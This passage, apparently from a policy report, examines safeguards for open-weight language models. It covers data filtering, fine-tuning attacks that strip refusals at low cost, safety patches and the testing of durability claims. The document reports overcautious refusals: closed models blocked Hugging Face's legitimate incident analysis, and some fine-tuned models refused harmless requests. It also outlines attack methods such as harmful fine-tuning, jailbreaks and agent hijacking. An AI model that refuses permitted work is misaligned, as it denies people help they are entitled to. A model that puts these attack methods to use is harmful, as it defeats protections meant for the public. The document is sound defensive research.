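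The researchers tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter used only the keyword list and deleted every document it caught, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Both filters deleted a lot of harmless biology, because the researchers preferred that to missing hazardous documents. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

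Filtering caused no apparent overall loss on tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge outside biology. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with two tests. In the first, the model chose among four answers. In the second, it never saw the alternatives together, so it couldn't compare them. They added the second because someone who always picked the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would score 46 per cent. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering.

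The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post hoc defences. Harmless fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

In one tampering test, the researchers disturbed the model's activations while it answered and left the weights alone. On multiple-choice questions, filtering came second to the combination of circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Filtering did better when the model couldn't compare the answers, so the researchers suspect that the model had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack, which is plausible but unproven. Circuit breaking also did better than filtering when an attacker put worked examples in the prompt. Models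 with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted both attacks better than models with only one, so a post hoc fix can still add protection to a filtered model.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the safeguards by training models on deliberately false biology. This mostly failed, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

### What 10,000 steps would cost an attacker

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost knowledge, and estimate that this would cost less than $100. One full attack takes close to ten hours on a single high-end graphics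 processor, at about $5 an hour.

Computing power is therefore not an obstacle, so the case for filtering has to rest on how hard the data is to get. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. *Deep Ignorance* argues that getting this text may be the hard part. The benchmark and the text that the researchers used for their attacks came from a project that reportedly cost over $200,000, and that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data. An attacker might need expert help to assemble the dangerous data itself.

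This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, though nobody knows how good the data has to be. It is weaker for fields where the relevant data is already public. A dataset is also as easy to copy as a model, so the expense protects the public only until someone shares the data or the retrained weights.

### Finer filters and larger models

Several studies from 2026 test ways to improve on filtering or test whether it works better in larger models. Most use a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because small models are too weak at dangerous tasks for a loss of skill to show.

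Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve biology. Their filter could delete individual tokens instead of only whole documents, so a news story could lose its medical sentences and keep the rest. For the largest model, this reduced performance on medical text to the level that an unfiltered model reaches with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when filtering whole documents. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did.

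When Rathi and Radford attacked the largest models, reversing the token-level filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing RMU. Reversing document filtering, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in that paper. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different subjects, model sizes and post hoc defences and defined recovery differently. But the tenfold figure should not be treated as a general property of filtering.

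In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. Spreading these steps through the main training run did little damage to the models' general abilities, which tend to suffer when developers apply such steps to a finished model. The models did lose some knowledge of biology.

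For the study's largest model, with about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the performance of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. This supports the idea that suppression works better during training than afterwards. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the model's training data, and attackers eventually defeated every method in the study.

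Larger models seem to lose more from filtering. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on others. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which filtered models can learn from the remaining text, while large models learn more about specific subjects. The larger filtered models were also harder to retrain, but this is partly because the attack used the same half-million tokens on every model, which is less relative to a larger model's training.

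The most direct challenge comes from biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) noted that researchers had not fully tested data filtering in specialised biological models against people who can fine-tune them. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran such a test on protein language models. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict, among other things, how a mutation affects a protein. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data.

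As the models grew, a filtered series improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered series at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the sequences the filter had removed then restored almost all the lost performance. Most of the data an attacker would need is public, and for the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $47 to $79.

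Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the protection, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 33 to 63 per cent of its gap in predicting viral mutations, depending on the test. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed better, so some of the protection remained.

Recovery became harder as model size increased, and Maiwald and colleagues think this difficulty could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, measured as a share of the original training, whereas the larger protein models needed more. Which trend holds for frontier models matters a great deal, though the largest model in these filtering experiments has only 6.9 billion parameters, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

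### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers used a language model to write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology from scientific abstracts, then put the abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

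How much this matters depends on what help the user needs. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract, so a model that answers them gives that person little extra help. It would be more worrying if a filtered model could combine many technical papers into a plan that the user could not have made alone, but the test doesn't show whether it can.

Some harmful abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering a whole field of science or engineering from training data can give durable protection, but that filtering for narrower scientific topics, or for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, has not done so. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because specialist facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can find, whereas a model needs no precise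 knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful task.

Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, much of which is ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking might leave a model that is bad at writing software, which is one of the main reasons people want a capable model. Roland and colleagues did filter out cybersecurity papers successfully, but they measured how well their models predicted such papers and did not test whether the models could hack. They acknowledge that cleanly separating wanted from unwanted abilities may be impossible when the two overlap substantially.

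Filters also make mistakes. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered models did about as well on the supposedly removed subjects as an unfiltered model given 85 per cent of the full training. A developer working with trillions of tokens in many languages will never have perfect labels. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They say comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

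### A decision made before training

The most durable safeguards known all act during the main training run, so they can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. Adding them to a finished but unreleased model would be expensive, because the developer would have to train it again from the start.

A rule requiring pretraining data filtering has to apply while the developer is still assembling the data. Under a policy that begins at release, a regulator could test the finished model, find that its safeguards are easy to remove, and block publication, but it could not require filtering without ordering the developer to train a new model. By then the developer has spent the training budget and has a strong incentive to offer a weaker post hoc fix instead.

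A test at release could still influence earlier decisions, because a company that expected regulators to test its model with the safeguards removed would have a reason to filter its training data. But Casper and colleagues warn that ineffective data curation may only become apparent at the end of a long training run. A developer could reduce that risk by testing its filter on small models first. A regulator could ask for those results, and a record of what the developer removed, before the main run begins.

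Roland and colleagues propose a design that would let developers leave more of the decision about what to remove until after training. Their method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into its module. The developer can keep the complete model for trusted users and delete the virology module, for example, before publishing the weights. In their tests this removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it worked better when labels were missing. With half the data unlabelled, the equivalent of the 85 per cent figure was 60 per cent. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have needed five runs.

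A regulator could require the developer of a model built this way to delete a particular module at release. But the developer would have to choose the sensitive subjects before training, so there would be no module to delete for a danger that nobody had anticipated. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on frontier models, and they don't know whether the separation survives the instruction tuning and other training that developers normally add afterwards.

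## The view that fixes should protect ordinary use and misuse be controlled elsewhere

Better pretraining comes too late for a company that has already downloaded a model and built a product on it. The company probably wants the model to behave safely and may need help keeping it that way, so some researchers design fixes for people in this position. A safeguard may still be worth having for someone who could remove it in minutes but doesn't want to.

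Others then have to deal with deliberate misuse. The main candidates are the services that host models, the businesses that build products on them, and the suppliers of the physical materials needed to make a weapon.

### Attackers who do not have the weights

A safeguard often protects whoever holds the weights. Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model as a customer-service assistant. The bank could remove the refusals but has no reason to. A customer who wants the assistant to write malware can only send it messages, so the refusals work as they would in a closed product, no matter how quickly a skilled person with the weights could remove them.

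The bank has even more reason to want protection against hijacking. An AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as reading email or running code) takes in text from strangers, which may contain instructions meant to turn the agent against its owner. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute (a US think tank), cites 2025 tests by a centre at NIST. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on the closed models GPT-5 and Opus 4. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Safeguards that a developer builds in before release can therefore make a large difference to people who never alter the model.

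### How people lose safeguards by accident

Many deployers do alter their models, though, usually to make them better at a particular job. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (January 2024), was an early warning that this can weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

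The harmless datasets matter most for ordinary deployers, such as Henderson and colleagues' example of a customer who adapts a model for a school app. FAR.AI's tests on the largest Llama 3 model show that the problem isn't confined to small models.

Because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, Henderson and colleagues concluded that safeguards were as easy and cheap to bypass in closed models with fine-tuning services as in open ones. They advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risk. They also wanted developers to warn customers that fine-tuning may remove safeguards, and to provide tools for restoring them.

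The comparison between open and closed models is somewhat out of date. Henderson and colleagues themselves thought that closed models might become easier to defend, though perhaps only if companies could inspect their customers' data. A company that hosts a model can test or repair a customer's fine-tuned version before anyone uses it, but nobody can enforce this for a downloaded copy.

More recently, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that people have published. The main study in their paper, *Safety Direction Adapter*, covered 14 models. Two were safety-trained originals, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. Eleven were public fine-tuned versions from the same two families. The last was the Llama model before its safety training, which they grouped with the fine-tuned versions.

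Han and Takahashi used 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts and gave each model four scores out of 100, where higher was better. The scores measured how well the model refused harmful requests, refused to help with cyber misuse, answered harmless requests, and did on general knowledge and reasoning.

The fine-tuned Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points below the original on harmful requests, 4.8 below on cyber misuse and 9.5 below on general ability. They were slightly better at answering harmless requests. The Qwen models' average score on harmful requests hardly changed, but they refused far more harmless requests than the original did, which lowered their score on those by 20.1 points.

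The averages hide large differences between models. A Qwen model fine-tuned for coding lost 13.5 points on harmful requests and 15.8 on cyber misuse. Another Qwen model gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, so it had largely become more reluctant to answer anything. Safety notes on the models' download pages poorly predicted how the models behaved.

We can't tell from these averages how common the damage is across all published models. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some whose developers had made them less safe, so not all of the loss was accidental. But the study shows that someone who picks a fine-tuned model from a public site can't assume it still has the original's safeguards.

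### How a safety patch works

Most deployers could not afford to repeat the original safety training on every fine-tuned model, and they may also lack the data for it. Han and Takahashi instead calculate a correction once from the safety-trained original and reuse it on the models fine-tuned from it.

The correction relies on a difference in how the original model processes harmful and harmless requests. The researchers run both kinds of request through the model and record its internal activations in each layer. They average the activations for each kind and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call $v$. For each selected weight matrix $W$ in that layer, the patch adds

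$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the patch. If the unpatched matrix turns an input $x$ into the output $y = Wx$, the patched one produces

$$y' = y + \lambda\,(v \cdot y)\,v$$

The patch multiplies the part of the output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main version of the patch, $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the small models, so that part grew by a fifth. The aim is to make a weakened signal strong enough to trigger a refusal again.

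Finding the directions took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. A deployer can load the patch into any model fine-tuned from the same original and remove it later. But fine-tuning may have changed the relevant direction. The similarity between the refusal direction in the original Llama model and in its relatives ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. Yet this similarity did not predict which models the patch would help.

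Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a patch rather than calculating one. Their method resembles TAR, the hardening method that simulates an attacker, but it repairs damage instead of trying to prevent it. They fine-tune a model slightly on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. They then hold the damaged model fixed and adjust the patch so that the patched model refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks well. Repeating these two steps trains the patch on progressively worse damage.

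Earlier patches often made models safer but less useful. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, strengthening an older method called RESTA raised the rate of safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent for a customer who had trained on harmful data, but the same setting cut a harmless customer's task accuracy from 50.4 to 6.3 per cent. With TRACE, the first customer's rate of safe answers reached 99.7 per cent and the second customer's accuracy stayed at 50.4 per cent.

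In all of Li and colleagues' tests on harmful or mixed training data, unpatched models gave safe answers 1 to 20 per cent of the time, and patched models did so at least 94 per cent of the time. The researchers used automated classifiers to judge safety and left tests of attacks designed to defeat the patch for future work.

TRACE is meant for a company that fine-tunes and hosts models for its customers. The company applies the patch to every customer's model and keeps the weights, so customers can't refuse the patch or remove it. This is a good way to repair hosted models, but it doesn't repair downloaded copies.

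The small prefix developed by Arif and colleagues is closer to an ordinary software update. A vendor can send it to customers between major releases, which typically come once or twice a year. The prefix reduced toxic output, and in answers to 144 prompts about professions, it reduced gender bias to nearly the level of a model trained specifically to avoid it. Its safety gains were comparable to those of a standard add-on with about 200 times as many parameters.

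### What the Safety Direction Adapter recovered

Han and Takahashi also tried their patch on two groups of larger models. The table shows the average change in each score, in points, for the main version of the patch.

| Original model | Fine-tuned models | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average of the four | Share of average loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
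| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 55% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 | 36% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | 10% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −11% |

The small Llama models had lost 4.2 points on average, and the patch recovered 2.3 of them, or about 55 per cent. On harmful requests alone, it added 8.5 points after a loss of 4.9, so the patched models scored higher than the original. The patch did nothing for general ability, where the loss was largest. The 55 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much safety it restored.

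The patch made every group of models worse at answering harmless requests. This is a particular problem for the small Qwen models, whose main fault was that they already refused too many such requests. The side effect was greater in the larger models, and in the 27-billion-parameter group it outweighed the gains. These groups were small, but the larger models are probably closer to what a business would deploy.

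Three of the eight small Llama models scored worse overall after patching, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Two of those three had scored better than the original before the patch. For this reason, Han and Takahashi want deployers with demanding safety requirements to test a model with and without the patch before releasing it. They describe applying it untested as a low-assurance option. The patch takes minutes to make, but the testing adds to the deployer's work.

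Some of the side effects may be avoidable. When the researchers used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts for calculating the direction, two models that the patch had made worse at answering harmless requests became better at it than before patching, though one of them lost some of its improvement on harmful requests. On the small Llama models, RESTA matched the new patch's average gain of 2.3 points. It slightly improved answers to harmless requests but gained less than the new patch on harmful ones.

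The exact percentages deserve little weight. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of about 276,000 judgements. Relying on a single judge could turn the measured safety gain for the small models into a loss. The researchers also drew their test prompts from the same benchmarks they had used to find the directions, so the patch might work less well on unfamiliar requests.

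Han and Takahashi say they do not claim robustness against people who have the weights or attackers who adapt to the patch. Excluding people with the weights is consistent with the patch's purpose, because the deployer applies it. Excluding adaptive attackers is more serious for a public product, since some users will keep trying until they get past the patch. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a security company, spent a week on one of Moonshot's Kimi models and got it to produce information about bioweapons and terrorist plots.

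The information in a published patch about a model's refusals could also help attackers weaken them. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their patches in stages, with a review for possible misuse. This is sensible, but it makes the patches harder for ordinary deployers to get.

### A patch protects only those who install it

A patch's effect on all the copies in use also depends on how many people install it. If a share $u$ of deployments install a patch that recovers a share $r$ of the loss, and every deployment has lost the same amount, the average recovery is

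$$\bar{R} = u \times r$$

Suppose there are 10,000 deployments and 40 per cent of them install a patch that recovers 55 per cent of the loss. The average recovery across all deployments is 22 per cent (0.40 × 0.55). That average combines 4,000 deployments that recover 55 per cent with 6,000 that recover nothing.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 belong to people who want the safeguard gone. None of them installs the patch, so recovery in this group is zero, and improving the patch wouldn't change that. Among the remaining 9,500, recovery is about 23 per cent.

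For everyone else, better distribution could matter more than a better patch. With uptake at 40 per cent, a perfect patch would raise the average recovery from 22 to 40 per cent. Doubling uptake to 80 per cent with the existing patch would raise it to 44 per cent.

Deployments also differ in how many requests they handle. If the 4,000 patched deployments handled 90 per cent of all requests, the average recovery per request would be about 50 per cent. If they handled only 10 per cent, it would be 5.5 per cent. A vendor should therefore start with the largest hosts and the most popular products. The benefit may be smaller than the formula predicts, because a company that keeps up with patches is probably also more likely to have tested its fine-tuned model and noticed a problem.

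The 40 per cent figure is invented, and common measures of how widely people use open models can't replace it. The Manhattan Institute, for example, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026. Download counts include people who fetch a corrected model, but they don't show how many others still run the old one. To measure uptake of a fix, researchers would need to know which version people are running.

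Hosting companies know which versions they serve, so they could publish how long they took to move to a corrected version and how much of their traffic still went to the old one. These figures would leave out private copies, which are the hardest for a vendor to reach.

The number of fine-tuned models is another obstacle. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, and the original developer is unlikely to test a patch on any but the most popular ones.

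### Marginal risk

Patches don't stop people who want harmful output, so supporters of this view need a separate reason to tolerate the release of models that those people can alter. They usually appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an attacker can get equally good help from a model released last year, a new model with removable safeguards adds little danger, and the safeguards can still benefit ordinary users.

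The US government took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It also argued that banning releases would make the missing evidence harder to gather. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the weights of models then available.

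That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of mid-2024, but it can't settle what to do about those of 2026. NTIA expected the balance of risks and benefits to change and left room for later restrictions. People who cite the report as a general defence of open weights leave this out.

Technology companies argued more broadly against restricting open weights in a July 2026 letter. The signatories oppose a ban, though they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Fortune reported that 25 companies had signed the letter when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which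 contains the full text.

Their main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also say that openness lets more people find and repair faults, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

An incident that same month supports the argument about defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to use leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to CBS News, they misclassified them as an attempted exploit. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it ran on its own servers.

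This is only one case, and closed-model companies could address the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. But it shows that refusing too much can itself harm security, which is a reason to take the side effects of patches seriously.

The letter is weaker on how to control misuse. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This works for frequent, limited harms such as scams, which a government can observe and respond to, but works badly for a biological attack, where the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Anthropic does on the other side.

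### Controls outside the model

Hosting services are the most obvious place to add controls. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. These companies can check identities, run external filters, ban customers and install patches for all their customers at once. An open-weight model used this way can have much the same protection as a closed one.

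But hosts have to pay for these measures, and according to the Manhattan Institute, competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that monitors its customers could lose business to one that doesn't, unless all hosts face the same requirement. Someone with bad intentions can also avoid hosts by running a smaller model at home.

Deployers control the product the public sees. They can test a model again after fine-tuning it, add filters and limit what an agent may do without human approval. These measures protect against accidents and misuse by the product's users, but they have no effect on someone who runs a private copy.

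Someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon needs ingredients and equipment, whichever model they use, so controls on physical materials can still apply to them. Suppliers can check who is buying, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks don't depend on any safeguard in the model, and they would work equally well against someone who learned from a textbook.

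It is uncertain how much controls outside the model can achieve. In his reply to the letter on Anthropic's website, Amodei warned that widely available materials might be enough to make an engineered virus. Purely digital harms have no comparable bottleneck, since a person can write malware, run a scam or generate synthetic child sexual abuse images without buying anything a supplier would question.

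### How small increments add up

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can accumulate. This is a serious problem for the marginal-risk argument, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose each new release raises the chance of a serious attack by 5 per cent of its previous level, and a regulator considers that too small to matter. After ten releases, the chance is

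$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times what it was at the start. The regulator has approved an increase of 63 per cent without ever approving one of more than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and some releases may add no risk at all. Defences may also improve over the same period. But a regulator who looks at one release at a time has no way to notice the total.

One remedy is to compare the risk from every release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with the risk from models already available. A regulator could also limit the total increase in risk, so that a release might be unacceptable even if it adds only slightly more risk than the one before. Both would require estimates of absolute risk, which are much harder to make than a comparison between two models.

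Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which existing models an open release is compared with. A closed model may be able to give the same dangerous help, but its developer can monitor requests and ban users, so counting that help as already available makes the marginal risk look smaller than it is. A fairer comparison would use the help an attacker can actually get, including from closed models whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

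This matters most when an open-weight model is the first to offer a dangerous capability without effective controls, because attackers have no equivalent model to use instead and the marginal risk may be large. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and its estimate has since fallen. A safety patch would still help ordinary users of such a model, but it would give no reason to think the release was safe.

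## How to test whether a safeguard lasts

A developer would have a better case for publishing a model with dangerous capabilities if someone could show that its safeguards survive tampering. But two prominent claims of durability failed when other researchers repeated the tests. The first dispute is therefore whether anyone can test durability well enough to rely on the result.

The main difficulty is that a developer has to settle on a safeguard before release, whereas an attacker can study the published weights before choosing a method. Testers therefore have to guess which methods attackers will choose.

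Companies that certify safes have a similar problem, and they handle it by limiting what they claim. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

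### What a test must fix in advance

Testers who gave a model's safeguards a similar rating would have to state which modifications they tried, how much effort they spent, which harm they measured and how useful the modified model had to remain. A poor choice of any of these can make a weak safeguard look strong.

Most tests cover only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that such testing is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safety, such as deleting some parameters, storing the weights less precisely or merging two models. Researchers have not yet tried these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. A safeguard hardened against fine-tuning could fail against any of them, and a test limited to fine-tuning would miss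 the failure.

An attacker's resources include training examples, computing time and skill. Testers can make a safeguard look more durable than it is by ending the attack early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and scored the models' harmful output from 0 to 1 during training. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended with a higher score than at release, and the average rise was 0.37.

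A rise alone isn't surprising, since almost any harmful training will increase a score that starts near zero. The smallest rise was only 0.02. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final score. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

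One defence held on one model, where the score never went above 0.07. But the defended model started at 42.5 per cent on a test of general ability, compared with 66.4 per cent for the undefended version, and a longer attack might still have worked. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a check from earlier security research, which is to plot the attack's success against its length. If doubling the length still increases success, the testers stopped too soon.

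Researchers also measure an attacker's effort in different units. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Some of this gap may come from the units, because one step can process dozens of examples. Results would be easier to compare if researchers reported effort in money and working hours.

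Skill is the hardest part of the budget to specify, because two teams with the same computers and data can get very different results if only one understands how the defence works.

The measure of harm can also be misleading. A model may fail a multiple-choice test but still explain the same facts in its own words, or it may stop refusing requests but give useless answers.

Testers also need to check that the model still works after an attack. Otherwise, they may count an attack that wrecked the model as a success and underrate the safeguard. They may also overrate a safeguard if they ignore the damage it does to the model, since a developer could get any model through a harm test by making it useless. Testers should therefore measure the safeguarded model's general ability before the attack and compare it with that of an undefended copy.

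### How small changes reversed published claims

The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR, which hardens a model against simulated attacks, and representation noising, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They concluded that it was the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing they considered. The developers of representation noising had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

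Qi and colleagues tested the models that the developers had released, mostly using attacks that the developers claimed their safeguards could withstand. Their simplest change was to run the same attack more than once. Training programs usually shuffle their examples, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. The original tests of representation noising ran without shuffling, so every repeat gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates left the protected model about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2.

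They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was an accuracy above 60 per cent, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones. The developers had done too few runs to see how much the results varied, but nothing suggests that they misreported them.

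Attacks also worked more reliably with widely used training software than with the developers' own code. After a small change of settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, so it gave much less protection once the training was stable. Testers can therefore find better attacks by asking why a defence works than by only varying the settings.

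An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any tampering. Its developers then found that biology text had contaminated the material the model was supposed to retain, and they released a corrected version.

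The corrected model didn't have this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8 per cent on a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4 per cent for the undefended model. A test limited to hazardous biology would have shown only the improvement.

To check whether a model has really lost some knowledge, Qi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it on material that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the knowledge comes back, it was still in the weights. Both methods failed this check.

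They also criticised how Tamirisa and colleagues had summarised their results. Of the 28 adversaries in the biology test, 20 used the same basic approach on the same text with different settings, and the main results table gave an average over all 28. Two of the 28 used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and these two largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30 per cent and two raised it to 70 per cent, the average would be about 33 per cent, which looks reassuring, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

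Chance still affects newer research. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared representation noising with a newer defence in three runs that differed only in their random choices. After one attack, the harm scores (lower is better) were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for representation noising and 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 for the newer defence. Someone who saw only the first run would have picked the wrong defence. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the attacked model's refusal rate differed by 20 percentage points between two runs of the same defence, but this was a difference of only two responses.

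*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each with different random choices. One small Llama model's harm score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the run, but fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. A few runs may therefore be enough to show that a safeguard fails badly, but ranking two similar defences requires many more.

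### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace these scattered tests with a common one. They tested 21 models with up to about eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of the same Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

They used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated accidents by using harmless text to fine-tune either the whole model or a small add-on. Another two used harmful examples instead, and one used harmful examples in French. Three more combined harmful examples with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past refusals. The last left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal representation of the prompt.

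For each model and each of the eight kinds of fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, varying the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024) and the prompt format. It used earlier results to choose what to try next. The total was 6,720 training runs. Every fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples. The researchers did not search for the best settings for the ninth kind of attack, because each run took about seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

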